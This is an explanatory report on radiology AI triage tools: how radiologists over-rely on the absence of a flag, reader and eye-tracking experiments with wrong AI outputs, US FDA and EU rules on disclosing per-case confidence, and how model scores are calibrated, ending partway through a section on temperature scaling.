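The 0.6% also applies only to the finding the software is built to detect. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 head CTs show a tumour and that the haemorrhage software flags them no more often than other scans. About 16 of the tumours would then be among the 806 unflagged studies. That is 2%, the same rate as in the full set, and these tumours would outnumber the missed bleeds by three to one. The absence of a flag doesn't justify looking less carefully for tumours, but a radiologist who stops searching early also stops looking for them.

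Radiologists can overlook large things they are not looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recounts an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times larger than an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. The article suggests that AI could help by highlighting every abnormality in an image. Triage software that detects only one condition cannot do this, and it might make the problem worse by drawing attention to that condition.

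*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites earlier research on detection aids that found stronger over-reliance when the marks appeared at the start than when they appeared after the reader's first decision. A triage result often comes even earlier, before the radiologist has opened the study. But a plain worklist flag has no location, so it cannot draw the eyes to one spot as detection aids can. Jessie Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists with AI spent less time on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

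### Experiments with wrong AI results

Researchers measure how far an AI error misleads radiologists by comparing readings of the same kind of case with and without the wrong output. Alberdi and colleagues did this with an older generation of detection software for mammograms. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of the readers who used it reported cancer, compared with 46% of a separate group who read without it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) cite these figures in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* and also ran their own experiment.

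*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known result, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, respectively. This is evidence that experience does not fully protect radiologists from wrong suggestions. However, the readers saw an explicit category for each mammogram, and an unflagged study comes with no such suggestion.

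The AI output in Bernstein and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment was closer to a triage flag. Radiologists decided whether each of 90 patients needed a follow-up CT, first without AI and then in three further sessions with invented AI results. In two of those sessions, the only output was the word "Normal" or "Abnormal", shown on the image and read aloud by the experimenter. Half of the patients had lung cancer, and the team deliberately labelled four of the cancers "Normal".

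Without AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of these four cancers. With the wrong label, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on the session. These figures come from only five radiologists, or 20 readings per session, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The cancers were also easy to see, unlike many that real software misses, and the word "Normal" is a stronger signal than a blank space on a worklist. Even so, a one-word result with no score or explanation led experienced doctors to miss cancers they had found before.

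#### Eye-tracking in Nottingham

According to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch's team hoped to use eye-tracking to understand how radiologists make decisions with AI. Taib, Partridge and colleagues in Nottingham have now done this in *Automation bias in action* (2026). Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read them again with a commercial detection aid that marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

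For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, or about ten cancers compared with five or six. With AI, readers also paused their gaze slightly less often on these mammograms, at 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the research team's explanation that "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" led to undetected lesions.

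The change in gaze seems too small to account for the whole loss. Fixations became about 6% less frequent, while sensitivity fell by nearly half. Some readers may have looked at the right place, felt some suspicion, and let it go because the AI had marked nothing there. (The average fixation also became slightly shorter, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but the team's abstract reports this for the normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives it for the missed cancers, probably by mistake.)

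Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found a similar pattern of changed judgements when their three radiologists reread the 758 mammograms with AI. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. As a team, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without AI and found 16 they had missed. Individual readers switched from positive to negative 168 times and from negative to positive only six times. Six weeks earlier, they had evidently been able to see the abnormalities they now dismissed. They had originally rated most of these in the middle of a five-point scale of suspicion, and they were more likely to dismiss subtle signs than obvious ones such as calcifications.

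Radiologists switched to a negative reading 168 times. In 57 of those cases the woman had cancer, and in the other 111 the switch avoided a false alarm. In ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, a much larger share of such switches would be correct. Deferring to a negative AI result can therefore make a radiologist more accurate overall but less likely to catch cancers the AI misses.

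On the 14 normal mammograms that the AI wrongly marked, the Nottingham readers recalled fewer women with the marks than without them, and median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. If they were simply deferring to the AI, they should have recalled more. The round with the marks always came second, and a general reluctance to recall in that round would explain this rise and part of the fall in sensitivity. Taib's team also reports that the readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, which such reluctance would not explain.

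#### Test sets and real worklists

All of these experiments used detection aids or invented AI results, and none put the images into a triage queue. They also included many more AI errors than a radiologist would normally see. The last row of the table is the triage example from earlier.

| Research | Output that readers saw | Cases without an AI finding that had the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues | Marks with scores | 14 of 20 (70%) |
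| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | Marks and scores | 118 of 482 (24%) |
| Bernstein and colleagues (chest X-rays) | "Normal" or "Abnormal" | 4 of 41 (10%) |
| Worked example | Flag or no flag | 5 of 806 (0.6%) |

(In the Nottingham experiment the AI may have marked the wrong part of some breasts with a missed cancer, so the readers did not necessarily see a blank result.)

It is unclear whether the experiments overstate or understate over-reliance in practice. They may understate it because a reader who notices that the AI keeps missing cancers should trust it less, whereas a hospital radiologist may see hundreds of correct negatives in a row. They may overstate it because people may try harder when a real patient could be harmed. Hall also reports that Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to the AI performing well might overlook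 a decline after a software update.

If the Nottingham drop applied to the five patients the AI missed in the worked example, radiologists would find about two of them instead of three or four. That would be one or two extra missed bleeds per 1,000 studies, which would be serious for those patients but hard for a department to notice. This is only an illustration, because the Nottingham drop was in breast cancer detection, and a bleed on head CT may be much easier to see than an early tumour.

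### Faster readings

Reading time is easier to measure than attention. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists for chest radiographs* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023) covered 18,680 chest X-rays. When the AI found no abnormality, radiologists who could see its result took a mean of 10.8 seconds, 18% less than the 13.1 seconds taken by those who could not.

In the second round, when the Nottingham readers used AI throughout, they spent a median of 25 seconds on mammograms without any marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found that mean reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13 with AI, a much larger drop than for chest X-rays.

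A shorter reading is not necessarily worse. A radiologist who has already found nothing may use a negative AI result to settle a last doubt, which would save two seconds without harming the patient. In the Swedish experiment, the time saved came with more missed cancers but also far fewer false alarms. Reading times show that radiologists respond to a negative result, but not whether spending the extra seconds would have improved the reading.

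### A triage tool in daily use

By far the largest source of evidence from routine care is a study of pulmonary embolism. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 CT pulmonary angiograms and 389 radiologists in one US health system, from years before the system introduced an AI triage tool until up to five years after. The tool moved scans with suspected clots to the top of the queue with an orange alert and left the other scans in place with a grey indicator.

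Radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of cases where it found no clot and 84% of cases where it flagged one. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones. But most patients have no clot, so accurate radiologists would agree with most negatives even if they never saw the grey indicator. The high agreement may therefore not reflect heavy reliance on it.

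Their data allow a test of this. Each percentage below is a share of all scans from the period with AI.

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist diagnosed no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| AI did not flag | 1.6% | 87.8% |

By these figures, radiologists agreed with 98.2% of the negatives (87.8 out of 89.4). The published 97% is lower because it is an average of the individual radiologists' rates, so a radiologist who read seven scans counts as much as one who read a thousand.

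Radiologists who read every scan without any AI result could produce exactly the four percentages in the table. This would happen if 10% of patients had a clot, the software had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98.2%, the radiologists had a sensitivity of 98.8% and a specificity of 99.3%, and the radiologists' errors were independent of the software's. They would agree with 98.2% of the software's negatives and 84% of its positives without deferring to it. The two rates differ because about 15% of the flags would be false alarms, while only about 1% of the negatives would be wrong.

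In 1,000 patients, this software misses ten clots, and the imaginary radiologists find nearly all of them. Suppose the grey indicator makes them overlook half. Doctors would regard that change as a disaster, but the radiologists' agreement with the software's negatives would rise only from 98.2% to 98.8%. The 97% agreement rate is therefore compatible with no deference or a great deal of it.

#### Changes over time

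Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, come to follow them too easily, or worried about legal liability if they disagreed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues do not claim to know which. This change in compliance, or how readily radiologists accept a flag, does not show that they became less careful with unflagged studies.

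The average disagreement rate for unflagged scans stayed at 2% to 3% throughout. This gives no sign of growing reliance on the AI, though such a crude measure could easily miss it. The rate did fall steadily for the median radiologist and the one at the 75th percentile, and among those who disagreed most often it fell and then partly rebounded. Growing reliance would produce such falls, but so could other causes.

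The overall rate of diagnosis is more reassuring. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.11% of scans before the software arrived and 10.25% afterwards. If they had begun to overlook half of the clots that the software missed, the rate should have dropped by about half a percentage point, which would probably show in samples of more than 50,000 scans. A loss could still be hidden, because the flags may have led radiologists to clots they would otherwise have missed, and because the patients had changed, with the share of scans from emergency departments rising from 56% to 75%. Mortality also stayed roughly the same, but missed clots would have to be common to affect it.

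Repeat scans can also point to possible misses. Among patients whom both the AI and the radiologist had cleared and who had another scan within 30 days, both cleared 87.1% again. In the remaining 12.9%, the AI, the radiologist or both now reported a clot. Some of these clots may have been present at the first scan, but others could have formed since, and doctors presumably ordered many of the repeat scans because the patient had new symptoms.

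The tool also did much less triage than its design suggests. For the median radiologist, 99.7% of the alerts came after they had opened the scan, so the AI served as a second check during the reading rather than a guide to what to read first. A radiologist who started on a scan with no alert could not safely assume the result was negative, because the software might still have been processing the images. Late results would weaken reliance on the absence of an alert, but they would also eliminate most of the time that triage could save.

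### Distrust and alert fatigue

Radiologists can also rely too little on AI. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from an algorithm. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

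*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, by Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, found widespread distrust of the tool in a survey of radiologists who read scans remotely for a US network. The tool showed its findings on head CTs during reading and could also help to set priorities. Of the 65 respondents, 12 agreed that false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable. A third thought the time spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits. Only two trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, and one respondent asked for it to be removed completely.

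Four of the 65 respondents (6.2%) agreed that they tended to scrutinize a study less thoroughly when the AI labelled it negative. With so few respondents, the true share among similar radiologists could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 15%. None of the 23 neuroradiologists agreed, but the difference between them and the other respondents could be due to chance.

The 6.2% figure should be read with some caution because it measures what radiologists notice about themselves and are willing to admit. Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that people can feel fatigue but that automation bias is "invisible from the inside". In the same survey, 35.4% of respondents agreed that the AI reduced the risk of overlooking a subtle haemorrhage on a busy shift. Anyone who believes this has a reason to feel safer when no alert appears, even if they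 do not knowingly search less.

A radiologist can distrust the AI's flags and still rely on their absence. Radiologists can reject an AI result that conflicts with their own impression only once they have formed that impression. A missing flag may affect them earlier by shortening their search, so that they don't see a bleed that is there and never notice a conflict.

Alert fatigue, the tendency to respond less as alerts pile up, could still protect unflagged patients. If Dixon and colleagues' result carries over to radiology, frequent false alarms make radiologists less likely to act on an alert and also less likely to rely on the absence of one. In the Goldsmith-Pinkham data, the median radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's key image in only 32% of notifications, and some radiologists rejected half of all flags. These radiologists may well read every scan as they always did. But if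 they also ignore the new reading order, correctly flagged patients lose the earlier reading that the hospital bought the software to provide.

AI can make radiologists more accurate overall even if its errors mislead them. In the chest X-ray experiment, readers were more accurate with AI than without it when the label was correct. Pesapane cites an article, published in the same journal a week after the Nottingham results, in which AI support brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Correct AI results greatly outnumber wrong ones in practice, so average accuracy can improve even while patients whose disease the AI misses are worse off.

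### The threshold and the balance of errors

When a hospital sets a high threshold for flagging, the AI flags few studies and a large share of them show the condition, which may lead radiologists to search them more carefully. More studies that show the condition also go unflagged. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein advises close attention to the threshold when the condition is rare, as in breast screening.

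His team's mammography simulation provides rough numbers for this. It modeled rule-out, in which no radiologist reads the images below the threshold, but the same data can describe triage, in which a radiologist reads them all. With the threshold at 0.20, Mirai would flag 25% of the mammograms. Cancer prevalence would be 2.2% in the flagged group and 0.26% in the rest, compared with 0.76% overall.

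Radiologists had missed 66 cancers in the flagged group. For illustration, Bernstein and colleagues assume that radiologists would find 30% of these, or about 20, if they read a group in which cancer was more common. In the unflagged group, radiologists had found 141 cancers that the model would have missed. If they read that group less carefully and missed one in seven of those, the extra misses would cancel the gain. A drop as large as the one in Nottingham would mean missing more than 60 cancers, three times the gain.

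With the threshold at 0.05, the flagged group would include 129 cancers that radiologists had missed, and finding 30% of them would add about 39 detections. Detection depended on the radiologist for only 30 cancers in the unflagged group, so missing all of them would still leave a net gain. But the software would flag 64% of all mammograms, too many for effective triage, and flagged patients would wait longer than with the higher threshold. Only 1.1% of flagged patients would have cancer, so it is doubtful that radiologists would still find 30% of the missed cancers.

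Bernstein and colleagues stress that the true figure is unknown and probably changes with the threshold. They propose measuring it by having radiologists read the same images without AI and then with AI at several thresholds. To study triage, the experiment would also have to include the unflagged images, which their rule-out design removes from the radiologist's list.

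## What do triage products disclose about their confidence?

Radiologists usually see only a flag for a suspected finding, and sometimes a notice that the software found nothing. The manual gives the product's average accuracy across patients rather than a figure for each scan. The official US definition of a triage device allows manufacturers to show little more, and neither US nor EU rules explicitly require them to show the software's confidence in its result for each scan.

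### What appears on the worklist

Software could report the head CT's score of 0.48 in several ways. A binary system would leave the scan unflagged, a graded one might label it "borderline", and a numerical one would show 0.48. The software could also add a margin of uncertainty, say 0.30 to 0.65. A wide range would indicate that the model has little basis for its answer.

Four tools from the research described earlier give an idea of what doctors get in practice.

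| Tool | When it suspects a finding | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism triage (Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues) | Orange alert, and the scan moves to the top | Grey indicator |
| Pulmonary embolism alert (Li and colleagues) | Pop-up message | No message |
| Haemorrhage triage (Arbabshirani and colleagues) | Highest priority | Routine priority, as before |
| Mammography detection aid (Taib and colleagues) | Mark with a score | No mark |

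The three triage tools give only binary signals. The mammography aid, which radiologists consult while reading, shows a numerical score, but it displays a cancer that scores just below its cut-off of 10 the same way as healthy tissue. None of the four products shows a margin of uncertainty.

The grey indicator does tell radiologists something that the pop-up cannot, which is that the software has finished and found nothing.

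Knowing whether the software analysed a scan can matter more than knowing the scan's score, because a radiologist who treats an unanalysed scan as negative is relying on a check that was never done. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 head CTs in the worked example, the software received 30 that it could not analyse, perhaps because the patient moved or the scanner used the wrong settings. At the same prevalence of 10%, three of the 30 would show a bleed, so an unanalysed scan would be about 16 times as likely to show one as a scan that the software had analysed and left unflagged (10% against 0.6%).

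### Average accuracy and the case on the screen

US rules require manufacturers to report a triage product's accuracy with its statistical uncertainty, for example as a confidence interval. This interval describes uncertainty about the product's average accuracy, not the model's confidence about a particular patient. If the software flags 190 of 200 test scans that show a bleed, its measured sensitivity is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. Testing it on 2,000 such scans, with the same sensitivity, would narrow the interval to about 94% to 96% but give the radiologist no new information about an individual patient.

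An average can also hide large differences among unflagged studies. Suppose that 106 of the 806 unflagged studies in the worked example scored between 0.30 and 0.50 and included four of the five missed bleeds, while the other 700 scored lower and included one. The chance of a bleed would be 3.8% in the higher-scoring group and 0.14% in the lower-scoring group. A reader could calculate only the overall 0.6% from the manual's figures, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

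Manuals must also break results down by factors such as disease stage, type of lesion and imaging equipment. Results by scanner are useful because a radiologist knows which scanner took the images. Results by size of bleed help much less with an unflagged study, since the radiologist would have to find the bleed before knowing which results apply.

Predictive values in a manual can be especially misleading if disease was far more common in the test set than on the hospital's worklist. If half of the test scans showed a bleed, the software in the worked example would have a positive predictive value of 90% on the test set, compared with 49% on the example's worklist.

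In *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), the American College of Radiology, a professional association, describes 510(k) summaries as the main public source of information on a device's performance and limitations. A 510(k) is the submission in which a manufacturer shows the FDA that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The college builds its public catalogue of radiology AI largely from these summaries. There appears to be no published count of how many authorized triage products report calibration or uncertainty, and producing one would probably require going through the summaries product by product.

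### Why the flag is binary

The FDA created the device class for triage software on 13 February 2018, when it granted a manufacturer's request to classify a new product. That product looked for blocked brain arteries, according to Thompson and colleagues. The FDA later added the class to the federal regulations as 21 CFR 892.2080 (FDA, 2020). Triage software is a class II device, so manufacturers must meet "special controls" on testing and labelling as well as the general rules for medical devices.

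The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces in full, bars triage software from marking or highlighting a location in the original image and from removing a study from the reading queue. The software must run in parallel with the standard of care, "which remains the default option for all cases".

That text does not mention scores. A stricter limit appears in the definition attached to the product code, the label under which the FDA files devices of one type. Under FDA's *Product Classification*, a triage device "does not provide information from the image analysis other than triage and notification". A 48% probability of bleeding would be information beyond triage and notification, so the definition seems to mean that a product with this code should not display it. CuraRad-ICH, a haemorrhage tool that the FDA cleared in 2020 according to Innolitics, has this code.

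The definition does not clearly require a binary flag. It covers software that "identifies or prioritizes" urgent imaging, and a manufacturer could argue that "urgent", "soon" and "routine" are all priorities. A worklist sorted by hidden scores might qualify on the same argument. The definition is short, and the FDA could read it differently.

Radiology regulators treat triage software, software that detects suspicious areas (CADe) and software that helps to diagnose them (CADx) as separate types of device. Diagnostic scores belong to CADx. Carey (2026) reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA regards CADx as software that provides "a diagnostic score for a suspicious finding" that the user has defined, and holds that this needs different evaluation methods from a detection task.

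Manufacturers have a practical reason to show only a flag. The American College of Radiology notes that the special controls for some detection and diagnosis products call for evidence that readers perform better with the software. For triage products, manufacturers need to show effective triage and accurate analysis by the software alone. A company that added a probability to its alert might therefore have to test radiologists with and without the software, which takes longer and can fail to show an improvement.

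A notification is also either sent or not sent, so someone has to choose the score that triggers it. A worklist doesn't need a threshold, because it can hold studies in any order, but products often use the same threshold for both.

### What the regulation asks manufacturers to test

The special controls require a description of the algorithms, tests planned in advance, and enough cases from important patient groups to estimate performance in each. The manufacturer must also show that the product provides effective triage, and the regulation gives "improved time to review of prioritized images" as an example of how to do so.

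That example covers only the patients who benefit, so a manufacturer could follow it without calculating the extra wait for patients whose bleed the software missed. The regulation also doesn't explicitly require a test of how carefully radiologists read unflagged studies.

It seems to rest on the assumption that triage doesn't change other patients' care. Passive notification fits that assumption better than reordering the worklist does.

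The labelling rules are similarly general about unflagged studies. Manufacturers must describe the intended patients and users, the compatible scanners and imaging protocols, and the situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality. A careful manufacturer would include false negatives among the limitations. But the regulation doesn't prescribe a warning that an unflagged study may still contain the finding, or require any worklist signal when the software fails to analyse a scan.

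### The 2022 letter about blocked brain arteries

FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (April 2022) is a letter to health care providers about one type of triage product, software that looks for blockages in the brain's large arteries. It warns that these products cannot rule out a blockage and that one may still be present when the software hasn't flagged the scan.

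The FDA said that "information from real-world use" had prompted the letter and suggested that providers might not know the software was for prioritization only. It warned that using the software to make a diagnosis could lead to missed or delayed diagnoses, injury or death. The FDA did not give a number of incidents or describe any patient, so the letter is good evidence that the regulator was worried about over-reliance, but readers can learn little from it about how common over-reliance was.

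The letter also warns that a manufacturer may have designed and tested its software for only some of the brain's large arteries. If the blockage is in another artery, the software can work as intended and still give no alert. A score wouldn't necessarily help, because the model might give such a scan a very low score. The FDA told providers to learn which arteries their product covers, from its labelling or from the manufacturer.

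Stroke alerts often go to the treating doctors as well as to radiologists, so radiologists may not be the main people at risk of mistaking a missing alert for a negative result. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the physician Vivek Bansal suggested that any over-reliance may come from a team trying to do the right thing under severe time pressure. A neurologist who has minutes to decide whether to prepare a patient for treatment may be tempted to rely on a missing alert before the radiologist has reported the scan.

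The American College of Radiology said in 2026 that some manufacturers' descriptions of the intended user don't distinguish doctors qualified to interpret the images from other staff who see the output. It wants manufacturers to supply products only to sites that train users and ensure the main clinical users can read the images without the software.

The FDA updated the letter in July 2023 to add a newly published study by Kunst and colleagues of how these products perform in practice, but left its recommendations unchanged. It also acknowledged that a product may perform differently once on the market than it did in the data the manufacturer submitted beforehand. A hospital therefore can't assume that a product is as sensitive in use as its manual states.

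### American guidance in late 2026

The FDA has since encouraged manufacturers to disclose more, mostly through non-binding documents. In 2024 it published guiding principles with the Canadian and British regulators, titled *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. They define transparency as how clearly the relevant people receive appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. "Logic" includes how the software reached a result, which could cover its confidence about a single scan. But a manufacturer could also satisfy much of the definition with a good manual.

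The FDA gave more detailed advice in January 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance on what companies should submit and how they should manage AI devices throughout their use. It was still a draft in July 2026, marked "Not for implementation". Its appendices cover designing for transparency, testing usability and writing a model card, a short standard summary of an AI model.

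*FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-Enabled Software Functions*, an analysis by the regulatory consultancy Emergo by UL, says the model card would cover the model's inputs, outputs and limitations. It also says that the user interface should build trust without encouraging people to accept outputs at face value, and that manufacturers should evaluate how users handle uncertainty. This is the closest the American documents come to addressing the problem of unflagged studies. But a model card describes the model in general, and even final FDA guidance would only recommend these measures, not require them.

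In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) states that the paper is neither draft guidance nor policy. One concern in the discussion paper is that generative models are non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs. If triage products adopted such models, a scan near the threshold might be flagged on one run but not the next, and radiologists could not see this from a worklist that showed only the flag. The FDA is accepting comments until 19 October 2026.

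#### The petition to skip premarket review

Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company, asked the FDA to exempt several types of radiology AI, including triage, from the 510(k) process under certain conditions. The exemption would have changed what manufacturers disclose. The company petitioned on 22 October 2025 and the FDA refused on 1 April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (2026).

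Only companies that already had a clearance for a similar device (for triage, a triage device) could have used the exemption. According to the American College of Radiology, their new duties would have included monitoring performance after sale, making AI results exportable, training users and providing access to the instructions within the software. None of these duties would have required a confidence score on the worklist, but exportable results would have made it easier for a hospital to find the studies the software had missed.

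Harrison.ai argued in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that the United States could be short up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and that AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. It blamed regulation for the gap. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, objected that a proposed exemption from FDA review would go well beyond small changes to existing products. Entirely new triage tools, including ones built on new kinds of model, could have reached patients without that review.

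The American College of Radiology was also worried about disclosure, because exempt products would have had no 510(k) summaries, the public's main source of information. If the FDA granted the petition, the college wanted public model cards and public summaries of performance after sale to replace them, so that hospitals could read these before signing a contract.

When the FDA refused the petition, Carey reports, it rejected the claim that radiologists would readily detect changes that made a product less safe because they look at the images themselves. The agency reasoned that, for an individual patient, nobody may know whether the software, the radiologist or both are right until a wrong output has contributed to a misdiagnosis. It also reviewed several years of clearances under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put every one of those submissions on hold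 at some point, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results, although many of the companies already had an earlier product authorized.

This is a strong argument for checking products before sale. But because the petition was refused, the extra duties it proposed on monitoring, training and exportable results did not become part of the regulation. The rules for the triage class are unchanged and still do not require products to show their confidence for each case.

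### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to naming the problem. It treats AI as high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess under EU device law. Triage software will often qualify.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks and, where applicable, information that helps users interpret the output. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and disregard it when necessary.

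Neither article explicitly requires a confidence score for each case. A manufacturer could argue that a flag, a clear manual and some training are enough for a radiologist who reads every study anyway. A regulator could reply that radiologists can't correctly interpret a missing flag unless they know whether the software analysed the scan. The regulator's argument seems stronger for a "not analysed" signal than for a numerical score.

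These duties do not yet bind medical devices. The EU Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. Products already on the market by then generally come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly, so a hospital could keep using an older triage tool that was never designed to meet them.

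### The arguments for hiding and showing the score

The most serious objection to showing a score is that doctors may use it to diagnose. A stroke doctor who sees a 2% probability of a blocked artery may decide that there is no blockage, even though nobody has tested the software for ruling one out. When the software misses a bleed, a low score could also reassure a hurried reader more than no score would.

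Readers can also mistake a raw score for a probability. A score of 0.62 might mean quite different things in two products. Before showing the score, the manufacturer would have to establish how far users can trust it at each hospital.

Clutter is a smaller problem, though a real one in a busy department. A head CT that went through separate detectors for haemorrhage, fluid build-up and fractures would arrive with three confidence scores, most of them low and of no use. Kocak advises designers to disrupt radiologists' thinking as little as possible, and a column of decimals on every study would add to the disruption.

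However, withholding the score has not kept triage software out of diagnosis. The stroke products in the FDA's letter were already supposed to give no diagnostic information, yet the agency had reason to think that doctors might be using them for diagnosis. People can also misread the absence of a flag. The FDA's answer to the petition strengthens the case for disclosure. If radiologists can't be expected to notice when the software is wrong about a patient, they would benefit from some warning of where it is most likely to be wrong.

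A score also makes other workflows possible. Kocak describes highly automated triage in which borderline studies must go to expert radiologists, and a plain flag doesn't show which studies are borderline.

A graded category such as "near threshold" would avoid some of these difficulties. It is harder to mistake for a precise probability than 0.48, takes up less room and needs to appear only on the studies it applies to. In the invented breakdown above, it would mark 106 of the 806 unflagged studies, including four of the five missed bleeds. The fifth would be among the 700 unmarked studies, which radiologists might then read even less carefully.

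The objections to showing confidence scores barely apply to showing that the software did not analyse a study. That status contains no results from image analysis, so it can't falsely reassure anyone about a bleed and would be hard to object to under the American definition. Manufacturers could add it without settling whether the model's confidence is reliable.

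## How is a model's confidence measured, and when can it be trusted?

A "near threshold" label helps radiologists only if the bleeds that the software misses tend to score near the threshold, and a displayed probability helps only if it is accurate. Hospitals can test both on past scans. In the research described below, the software had low confidence in its results for some of the bleeds it missed, but for others it was as confident as it was for normal scans.

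### Scores, probabilities and doubt about a probability

Three quantities can look alike on a screen. A raw score of 0.48 only ranks a scan against other scans. A calibrated probability of 48% means that about 48 of every 100 patients given that figure have a bleed. A margin of uncertainty, such as 30% to 65%, shows how far off the 48% might be.

Gamble, Faghani and Erickson (2024), in *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning*, note that the raw outputs of radiology models have the mathematical properties of probabilities but do not represent the true chance of disease, because they are not calibrated.

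*TrustNet*, a paper on detecting strokes in CT images, distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, gives blurring from a patient's movement as an example of noise and rare types of tumour as an example of a gap. Repeating the scan can fix the blurring, but it won't help with a type of tumour that hardly appeared in the training data.

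### Checking scores against outcomes

A reliability table compares a model's scores with what the patients turned out to have. This one uses the 1,000 head CTs from the worked example and again splits the unflagged studies at a score of 0.30. The average scores and the split of the flagged studies are invented for this table.

| Score | Studies | Average score | Bleeds | Share with a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
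| Below 0.30 | 700 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.14% |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 106 | 0.40 | 4 | 3.8% |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 110 | 0.65 | 25 | 23% |
| Above 0.80 | 84 | 0.92 | 70 | 83% |

In a calibrated model, the average score and the share with a bleed would roughly agree in every row. Here the scores are too high throughout. They add up to 226 expected bleeds, but only 100 patients have one. The woman with the headache scored 0.62, so her real chance of a bleed would be about 23%. If her scan had scored 0.48, her chance would be about 4%.

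This model ranks patients well even though its probabilities are wrong. Conversely, a model that gave every patient a 10% chance of a bleed would be perfectly calibrated, because 10% of them have one, but it would be useless for triage because it would rank them all the same.

Researchers often summarize the table with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and outcome, weighted by the number of studies in each row. Here it is about 13 percentage points. Most studies on a real worklist have very low scores, so the average can be small even when the scores just below the threshold are very inaccurate.

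The rows for unflagged studies are the hardest to check because missed bleeds are so rare. Four bleeds in 106 studies is 3.8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 9%. The rate in the lowest row depends on one patient, and at that rate a hospital would need about 20,000 studies to see 20 bleeds with scores below 0.30.

### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling is among the simplest corrections. It divides the network's raw output, which is the logarithm of the odds, by a number called the temperature. Developers choose the temperature that best fits a set of scans with known answers. At a temperature of 2, the odds become their own square root:

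score 0.98: odds of 49 to 1 become 7 to 1, or 0.875
score 0.50: odds of 1 to 1 stay at 1 to 1, or 0.50
score 0.02: odds of 1 to 49 become 1 to 7, or 0.125

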